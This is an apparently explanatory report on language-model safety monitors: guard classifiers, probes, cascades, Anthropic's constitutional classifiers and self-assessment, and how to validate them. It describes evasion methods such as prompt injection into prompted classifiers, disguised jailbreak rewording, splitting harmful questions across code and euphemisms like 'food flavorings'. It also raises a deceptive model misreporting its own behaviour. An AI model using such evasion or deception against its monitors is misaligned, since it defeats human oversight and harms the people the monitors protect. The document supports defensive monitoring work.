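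Length can also distort the scores of harmless transcripts. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, lengthened transcripts of an agent making bank transfers. Beyond 30,000 tokens, standard monitors gave the harmless transcripts higher suspicion scores than the malicious ones. If this holds for most pairs of one harmless and one malicious transcript, the AUROC is below 0.5, and changing the threshold won't make the monitor useful.

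Session length affects monitors unevenly, and averages over several models can hide this. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), which tested seven monitors on sessions of 2 to 64 turns, average performance fell smoothly as sessions got longer, but no single monitor followed that curve. Two were nearly perfect on short sessions and barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-session results indicated the drop. An operator therefore has to test the particular model at the session lengths it will handle.

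*LongGuard* (2026) describes two tests that can show why a classifier fails on long inputs. One surrounds a short harmful text with neutral text, which makes the input longer and the harmful share smaller. The other repeats the harmful text until the input is equally long. If the classifier misses the harm only in the first test, the cause is dilution, and splitting the input into pieces should help. If it also fails the second, length itself is a problem.

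Extra text can affect a classifier's verdict even when the input isn't very long. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) examines five guardrails for systems that add retrieved documents to the prompt. Adding a single harmless, irrelevant document changed some of their verdicts.

Conversations that start innocently and become malicious over several turns are also hard to classify, because they may contain no single message that justifies a flag. Kramár and colleagues' selected probe missed 26% of these attacks, compared with 14% for prompted Flash and 21% for Pro. The probe's training data included only 41 attacks of this kind. However, Flash flagged 20% of harmless conversations about security, while the probe flagged 11%. Both false-alarm figures are rough, because they appear to come from only 61 conversations.

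### Harmless rewording

A classifier should give two texts with the same meaning the same verdict. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested whether guard models do this when they judge an AI system's responses. In one example, a guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a 98% probability of being safe but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 41%, although both are refusals.

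Pinneri and Louizos had a small language model paraphrase each response, then used the same model to discard paraphrases that changed the meaning. The flip rate is the share of responses for which the guard gave at least one paraphrase the opposite verdict. They calculated it separately for responses that the guard had originally rated unsafe (at most 25% likely to be safe), ambiguous, or safe (at least 75%). The last two columns show the average flip rate across the three groups before and after the training described below.

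| Guard model | Rated unsafe | Ambiguous | Rated safe | Average | Average after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50% | 83% | 0.25% | 45% | 25% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75% | 77% | 0.80% | 51% | 18% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60% | 24% | 0.06% | 28% | 9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 36% | 49% | 0.77% | 28% | 15% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 39% | 50% | 0.58% | 30% | 16% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53% | 51% | 0.49% | 35% | 7% |

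Flips among ambiguous responses are unsurprising, because a small change in the score can cross the threshold. Flips among responses rated unsafe are more worrying, because a harmful response could get through after an innocent rewording. But this group seems to have contained few responses, given round figures such as 50%, 60% and 75%. The averages also give all three groups equal weight, so they greatly exaggerate how often a guard would change its verdict on ordinary traffic, where most responses are plainly safe.

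The flip rate also rises with the number of paraphrases, because an input counts as flipped if one paraphrase changes its label. Some flips may be justified because the paraphrase changed the meaning. In a separate check, just over 90% of the pairs that the small model accepted as equivalent were equivalent.

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to be consistent, without using any human labels. For each set of paraphrases, they chose a target score, t, and adjusted the guard to reduce the average distance from it:

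loss = (1/n) Σ |pᵢ − t|

Here, pᵢ is the guard's probability that paraphrase i is safe, and n is the number of paraphrases. Using the average score as the target made the guards more likely to call everything safe and lowered their accuracy. A better rule set the target according to how the scores were spread. If a few paraphrases had unusually high safety scores, the target was the 25th percentile, which kept those few from pulling the rest towards "safe". If a few had unusually low scores, the target was the 75th percentile. Otherwise, it was slightly below the median.

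Training with this rule cut the average flip rate by 45% to 81%. On a separate set of labelled responses, accuracy rose by one to three percentage points for five of the guards and hardly changed for the sixth. Expected calibration error fell by up to 40%, though calibration was not a training objective.

The improvement carried over only partly to styles not included in the training, such as legal language and pirate talk. For Llama Guard 3 8B, the flip rate fell from 58% to 37% among responses rated unsafe but rose from 6.5% to 10% among those rated safe. Before the training, the unusual styles had already raised its flip rate on safe responses from 0.25% to 6.5%. For Granite Guardian 8B, the rate fell from 20% to 17% among unsafe responses and rose from 19% to 27% among safe ones. More flips among safe responses mean more false alarms for a filter whose traffic is mostly harmless, although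 Pinneri and Louizos present these tests as evidence that the gains generalise.

Guard models can also be sensitive to which model wrote the text. Liu and colleagues compared guards on responses from ten language models. The first Llama Guard had an expected calibration error of 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 but 49% on those from Solar. Meta trained this guard on responses from its own Llama models, which may explain the difference, but the samples were small, with only 33 to 69 responses from each model. Operators should therefore test the guard again when they replace the model being monitored.

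### Instructions and untrusted text in one input

A prompted classifier is structurally vulnerable to deliberate evasion because its policy, its exemplars and the item to judge all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. The operator wrote the policy and exemplars, but an attacker may have written the item, and nothing in the model's design prevents it from treating the attacker's words as instructions. Text that tries to exploit this is called a prompt injection.

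Marking where the item begins and ends isn't enough to prevent injections. Martin and Roger put tags around each transcript in their study of training across domains, but the untrained Qwen3 model was still very vulnerable to them.

Fine-tuned guards also take their instructions and the item as one input, but their weights contain much of the task, so an injection has less to override. They can still react to words instead of meaning. Liu and colleagues gave six guards a message containing only the word "unsafe". The probability of "safe" was lower than for a blank message, falling from 76% to 18% for the first Llama Guard and from 91% to 53% for Llama Guard 3. WildGuard's fell only from 99.5% to 92%.

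A probe calculates its score by applying fixed weights to a model's activations, so it has no instructions that text in the item could override. But the activations depend on every word of the item, so an attacker can still change the score by changing the text.

Training can make a language model harder to mislead, even outside the training domain. Martin and Roger added injections to users' messages in conversations about cyberattacks and trained Qwen3 to classify the conversations correctly anyway. They then put similar injections into the AI's messages in transcripts of coding agents, and the trained model resisted these better than the untrained one.

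The size of the benefit depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. With a well-chosen rate, training on cyberattack conversations without injections worked almost as well as training with them, so part of the robustness came from learning the classification task. The test injections were similar to those in training, so the result doesn't show how well the model would classify conversations containing new kinds. All the prompts were zero-shot.

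### Known jailbreaks and automated red-teaming

A jailbreak is a request altered to get past a model's safeguards. Kramár and colleagues tested their monitors on about 17,000 prompts made with publicly known jailbreaks. In a second test, called automated red-teaming, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote 431 attack requests to disguise them. Another model checked that the disguised requests still produced harmful answers, so that misses couldn't be due to requests becoming harmless.

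The table shows the selected probe with both of its thresholds. The second threshold is higher and comes from the comparison that gave misses a fifth of the weight.

| Monitor | False alarms, ordinary prompts | Misses, known jailbreaks | Misses, automated red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 8.7% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.2% | 10.6% | 33.9% |
| Selected probe, first threshold | 0.7% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
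| Selected probe, second threshold | 0.2% | 7.7% | 69.6% |

With its first threshold, the probe missed far fewer known jailbreaks than either prompted model, but it missed more of the disguised requests than either, and twice as many as Flash. Flash beat Pro on both tests. One plausible reason for the probe's uneven results is that known jailbreaks often leave much of the original request intact, so a probe that looks for the few most suspicious words can still find it. When the whole request has been reworded, a monitor has to work out what the user is asking for, which a language model does better than a small probe.

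Part of the probe's advantage on known jailbreaks came from its threshold. At the second threshold, the probe has about the same false-alarm rate as Flash on ordinary prompts, and the two are almost equal on known jailbreaks. The probe misses more than three times as many disguised requests as Flash does.

By contrast, *Activation Monitoring*, an earlier comparison of probes and text classifiers, concludes that probes are more robust to adversarial pressure, however much access the attacker has. Both findings could be right, since the ranking depends on the kind of attack and on how capable the text classifier is. None of these adversarial tests is known to have used a prompt with exemplars, so how exemplars affect resistance to attack remains an open question.

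### Confidence under attack

Jailbreaks can make a classifier's confidence misleading even when its verdicts are mostly right. Liu and colleagues measured expected calibration error on the plain harmful requests in HarmBench and on a related set of requests altered by jailbreaks.

| Guard model | Plain requests | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 68.1% | 69.3% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 30.3% | 59.6% |
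| Llama Guard 3 | 8.8% | 46.2% |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 50.5% | 40.4% |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 59.4% | 54.4% |
| WildGuard | 6.3% | 34.9% |

All six guards were worse calibrated on the jailbreaks than on ordinary prompts, where their average calibration error ranged from 14% to 29%. But only the three guards that were best calibrated on plain HarmBench requests were much worse on the jailbreaks than on those requests, and the two Aegis guards were better. None of the three corrections that Liu and colleagues tried brought any guard's calibration error on jailbreaks below 26%.

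WildGuard's calibration error is odd because its F1 on the jailbreaks was 92.8%, which means that at most 13% of its verdicts were wrong. Even if WildGuard had been completely confident in every mistake, the mistakes would account for at most 13 points of the error. Unless the published figures are inconsistent, the rest must come from correct verdicts that WildGuard gave with too little confidence. If so, the jailbreaks moved many harmful requests close to the threshold without getting them past it, and an operator who raised the threshold to reduce false alarms would let many of them through.

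Jailbreaks had much less effect on how well guards judged responses. Liu and colleagues tested nine guards on nearly the same responses with plain and jailbreak versions of the requests. The average calibration error was 19.8% with the plain requests and 20.3% with the jailbreaks. This makes sense because a dangerous answer usually looks dangerous even when the user has disguised the question.

### Attackers who adapt

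A miss rate on a fixed set of attacks is an average, but a real attacker can keep using whichever attack works. A monitor that misses 2.4% of known jailbreaks might miss a small share of attempts from every method, or it might miss nearly every attempt from one method. In the second case, the monitor offers almost no protection once an attacker finds that method.

Attackers can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

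1 − (1 − 0.2)^10 = 0.89

The real figure would be lower because some requests are hard to disguise and fail every time. Repeated attempts also give the operator more chances to notice the account.

Each request in the red-teaming set that Kramár and colleagues call "adaptive" comes from a single attempt. In preliminary tests on 100 requests, they let the attacking model make up to ten attempts and told it after each one whether it had got past the monitor. This worked no better than making the same number of fresh first attempts. Showing the attacker other successful and failed attempts gave it a negligible advantage.

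In these tests, one automated attacker learned little from feedback, but a skilled person or a newer model might learn much more. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and they cite work arguing that stopping such attacks may be impossible. The 20.7% and 42.5% miss rates are therefore better read as minimum estimates for a determined attacker than as typical ones.

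## Combining monitors and checking them in use

In the Gemini study, the probe and the prompted classifiers did best against different kinds of attack, and the probe needed far less compute. An operator can use both in a cascade, where the probe passes only some items to a prompted classifier.

### A cascade with two thresholds

Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score. The system passes items that score at or below the lower threshold and flags items that score at or above the upper one. It sends the rest to a prompted Gemini model, whose verdict is final.

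In an invented example, 1,000 of a million messages are harmful. The prompted classifier misses 10% of the harmful messages it receives and flags 5% of the benign ones.

| | Harmful | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Probe passes | 50 | 949,050 |
| Probe flags | 500 | 100 |
| Probe sends on | 450 | 49,850 |
| Prompted classifier then flags | 405 | 2,493 |

The cascade flags 905 harmful messages and 2,593 benign ones, so its miss rate is 9.5% and its false-alarm rate is 0.26%. A better prompted classifier could improve both figures, but it could not correct the probe's decisions on the 50 harmful messages it passed or the 100 benign ones it flagged, because the classifier never receives them. The messages it does receive were hard for the probe and are probably harder than average for a language model too. The classifier's error rates on ordinary traffic are therefore a poor guide to its error rates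 in a cascade.

The cost per item is

cost = cost of probe + (share sent on) × cost of prompted classifier

In the example, the prompted classifier runs on about 5% of messages, so the cascade uses roughly a twentieth of the compute of running the classifier on every message.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the prompted classifier, the cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. Sending about 8% of items to Flash gave a lower error than any probe or language model alone. These two results probably come from different settings, since a fiftieth of the cost implies sending Flash about 2% of items if all items cost the same. The error bars are wide and overlap, so the evidence that the cascade saves money is much stronger than the evidence that it is more accurate. The study used the same fixed instructions here as elsewhere and mentions no exemplars.

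### Anthropic's two-stage classifiers

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are fine-tuned on synthetic examples that a language model writes from a "constitution", a document setting out permitted and restricted content. The first version, from 2025, used separate classifiers for requests and responses. It added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of production traffic.

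*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways attackers got past classifiers that judged the request and the response separately. They scattered a harmful question across functions in a piece of code, or had the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings" in its answer. The researchers replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges the response together with the request. The safeguards then needed about 50% more compute, so the researchers built a cascade to reduce it.

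Human testers tried to break each system with attacks that would work on eight target questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries by testers | Per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and response classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 |
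| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 |

The cascade seems to have been about as robust as the single exchange classifier, but the tests found only two and five vulnerabilities, so the true rates could easily differ by a factor of three. The questions and the payments to testers also changed between the tests. Experts outside the bounty programme found attacks on the cascade that worked across the questions, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

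In this cascade, a small language model checked everything and sent about 10% of traffic to one three times its size. The whole system cost 5.4 times less than the original exchange classifier. Much of the saving came from a more efficient large classifier, which alone was three times cheaper than the old one. The small model ran on all traffic at a third of the large one's cost per item, so it accounted for most of the remaining cost:

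(1/3) / (1/3 + 0.10) = 77%

The final system screens traffic with a linear probe and sends suspicious exchanges to a combination of a probe and a fine-tuned classifier. It uses one-fortieth of the compute that the exchange classifier needs. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that made the system answer all eight test questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's.

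In these cascades, an attacker who gets past the weak monitor is never checked by the strong one, as Cunningham and colleagues pointed out in their earlier study of probes. Tests on fixed data can hide this weakness. They suggested letting the weak monitor sort items into harmless, harmful and unsure, as the Gemini cascade does, but that doesn't remove the weakness. An operator can at least look for harmful items that got through by sending the strong monitor a random sample of what the weak one passed.

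### Why the errors have to differ

Suppose two monitors each have a 1% false-alarm rate and a 10% miss rate, and the system flags an item only if both do. If f₁ and f₂ are their false-alarm rates and ρ is the correlation between their false alarms, the combined false-alarm rate is

f₁f₂ + ρ√(f₁(1 − f₁)f₂(1 − f₂))

The same formula gives the share of harmful items that both catch, with catch rates in place of false-alarm rates.

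| Correlation | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.31% | 16% |
| 1 | 1% | 10% |

If the monitors' errors are independent, the second monitor cuts false alarms a hundredfold and less than doubles the misses, a far better trade-off than raising one monitor's threshold would usually achieve. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, false alarms fall only threefold. If the monitors always make the same mistakes, the second adds running costs without improving accuracy.

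There is some evidence that probes and language models make different mistakes. In Cunningham and colleagues' earlier study, the cascade sometimes did slightly better than its strongest classifier alone, even though the weaker classifier could only remove items from consideration. They attribute this to uncorrelated errors, which would let the weaker classifier screen out many of the stronger one's false alarms but few of its correct flags. *Constitutional Classifiers++* also reports that combining a probe with a separate fine-tuned classifier was more robust than either alone.

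Running the same prompted classifier several times provides much less independence. If a benign item has a 30% chance of being flagged on each run, requiring three flags out of three cuts that chance to 2.7%. But a benign item that the model misreads every time will be flagged however many runs there are. Requiring all three flags also means missing more harmful items, since one with an 80% chance of being flagged on each run has only a 51% chance of being flagged on all three.

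*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes the use of such panels at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools and has prompted models check outputs for student safety and teaching quality. The panels, softer rubrics and a different choice of model for each check together cut confirmed false alarms by 99% and raised precision from 0.6% to 49%. The abstract mentions rubrics but no exemplars, and gives no separate figure for the panels. All 21 checks still caught every item in a synthetic set of egregious failures, but repeated runs are most likely to agree on failures of that kind, so the set would hardly show any loss on borderline cases.

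### A model that judges its own conversations

Since June 2026, Anthropic has used self-assessment, in which Claude judges each conversation it has just taken part in. The system appends a short instruction after each response (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*). Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. The model has already processed the conversation and stored the computation, so it only has to process the instruction and write a short answer.

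This system combines prompting with training. According to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the system, Anthropic first trained Claude on assessments by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which had the full safety rules. It then used reinforcement learning to reward Claude for correct formatting and classification, and for priority scores close to the stronger model's. The assessments add less than 2% to computing costs.

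At a 1% false-alarm rate, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. 凤凰网 reports that, across four model sizes at the same false-alarm rate, the share caught rose from about 16% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest.

The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it doesn't account for harm that both miss. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful conversations and the reference classifier flags 800 of them, with no false alarms. Self-assessment flags 78% of those, or 624. It might catch all, none or some of the other 200, so its true catch rate could be from 62% to 82%. Training on a stronger model's verdicts makes a rate near 62% more plausible if that model and the reference classifier miss the same kinds of harm.

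Agreement with the reference can also include shared false alarms. If one conversation in a thousand is harmful and the reference has a 10% miss rate and a 0.5% false-alarm rate, only 15% of its flags are correct. A monitor could then match 78% of those flags without catching any harmful conversations. The better agreement on high-priority cases makes such an extreme result unlikely here, but ruling it out would require people to read a sample of the conversations.

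The system's findings are better evidence. 凤凰网 reports that it uncovered a single customer responsible for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, and a group using Claude Code to automate scams. Zhang and colleagues say that other methods had missed some of the large-scale misuse it revealed. This shows that self-assessment adds to Anthropic's other monitors, but it doesn't show how much misuse gets past all of them.

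Anthropic groups each day's self-assessment flags by organisation and sends accounts with several high-priority flags to its safety staff. It doesn't use self-assessment as a filter, for which a 1% false-alarm rate would be far too high. If false alarms were independent and occurred at that rate, an account with 100 harmless conversations in a day would have about a 0.3% chance of five or more flags. But a security researcher's conversations all resemble one another, so one misunderstanding could produce dozens of flags. Anthropic can state in the instruction which work is authorised.

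The main objection to self-assessment is its lack of independence. O'Shei (2026) argues in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* that even a weak separate moderation model is at least isolated from whatever jailbreak worked on the main model. Self-assessment uses the same weights as the main model, with the attacker's text still in the context.

A model can still be useful for checking its own exchanges, because it can answer a question even when it recognises it as harmful. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) found that Claude 3.7 answered up to 30% of the queries it had correctly identified as harmful, and Mistral Large more than half. Asking the model afterwards whether the query was harmful could catch such cases. It is less clear how well this works after a deliberate jailbreak. Anthropic tested self-assessment as a real-time filter and found that it cut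 attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 attributes the weak result to attackers learning from each block which wording to avoid, but weaknesses shared between answering and self-assessment could also have contributed.

The loss of independence matters most if the model itself is the danger. A model that deceives its users could also give a deceptive assessment of its own behaviour, so monitoring for deception needs a separate judge.

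### Searching old conversations for misuse

Operators can also use a prompted classifier to search records after a safeguard has failed. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for biological weapons didn't run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports this, citing Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.

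Anthropic prompted Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message people had sent in that period for harmful biological content. The article doesn't mention any few-shot examples. Sonnet flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Origin of flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not stated |
| Deliberate attack exercises by contractors | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
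| Other contractor work | 62 | 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 92 transcripts, though a handful of conversations had possible harmful uses as well as legitimate ones. For the 62, the only remaining doubt is whether the readers judged correctly. The 30 are weaker evidence because they are a random sample of 378. Even with none of the 30 concerning, up to about 35 of the 378 could be, at 95% confidence. This group matters because Anthropic says a malicious person could probably have got a job as one of these testers.

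The larger uncertainty is about the transcripts that Sonnet didn't flag, and the article mentions no check of them. Reading a random sample would hardly help. Even if 3,000 unflagged exchanges contained nothing harmful, the rate could still be 0.1%, or 133,000 harmful exchanges in the whole set. Anthropic could run a better test by identifying the attack exercises that sought biological weapons information and counting how many Sonnet had flagged. This would directly estimate the miss rate, though only for people who write like professional testers.

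### How many labelled items a check needs

Suppose a monitor has a true false-alarm rate of p. The probability that it raises no false alarms on n randomly chosen benign items is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so

p ≈ 3/n

Showing that the false-alarm rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 benign items with no false alarms, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. A monitor with a true rate of 0.05% easily meets the 0.1% target, but it still has a 78% chance of failing the test by raising at least one false alarm in 3,000 items. Each false alarm raises the number of items needed.

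| False alarms found | 95% upper bound | Items needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10,500 |

An operator can measure false alarms without having people label every item by running the monitor on a random sample of real traffic and not acting on its verdicts. People then have to read only the flagged items, because only those can be false alarms. Anthropic's figure of 0.05% for its final constitutional classifier came from such a test, so it is an upper limit on the false-alarm rate even if every flag was wrong.

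Measuring the miss rate takes much more labeling. The same formula applies, so 30 harmful items with no misses support a miss rate below 10%, and 300 support one below 1%. But if one item in a thousand is harmful, someone would have to label about 30,000 random items to find 30 harmful ones. Operators therefore use past incidents, staged attacks or synthetic examples, and the measured miss rate applies to real misuse only to the extent that real misuse resembles them.

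A few labelled examples can be enough to specify a monitor but not to validate it. Suppose an operator has eight examples, four of them benign, and keeps them all out of the prompt for testing. Even if the monitor classifies all four benign examples correctly, its false-alarm rate could be as high as 53%. If the operator puts the examples in the prompt instead, they can't serve as a fair test, because the prompt contains their answers.

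The bounds also assume that the items are independent and that nobody has used them to improve the monitor. Three thousand messages from ten users provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent messages. An operator who adds a sentence to the policy to fix two false alarms needs a new sample to show that the false alarm rate has fallen.

### What to retest after a change

After rewording the policy or changing the label words, an operator should run the old and new prompts on the same benign and harmful items and read the cases where the verdicts differ. Some of the differences will be chance variation between runs.

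New exemplars require the same comparison, and the threshold and any temperature fitted to the scores need to be checked again. Results should be broken down by type of harm, since one mislabelled exemplar can cause the classifier to let through a whole category while barely changing the overall error rate. If the system retrieves exemplars for each item, adding to the library can change verdicts even if nobody has edited the prompt.

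Replacing the classifier's underlying model requires a full validation, including a new threshold and a fresh sample of traffic. The new model may tend to output a different label word or use a different range of confidence scores, and its interface may not provide token probabilities.

When the monitored model changes, a probe will need retraining, and the acceptable error rates may also shift. For example, Anthropic gave its classifiers a larger safety margin for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models, accepting more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses. In a cascade, a retrained probe sends a different mix of items to the prompted classifier, so the classifier's error rates need to be measured again on that mix. With self-assessment, every new version of the model is also a new version of the monitor, so each release needs the checks for a changed model as well as those for a changed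 monitor.
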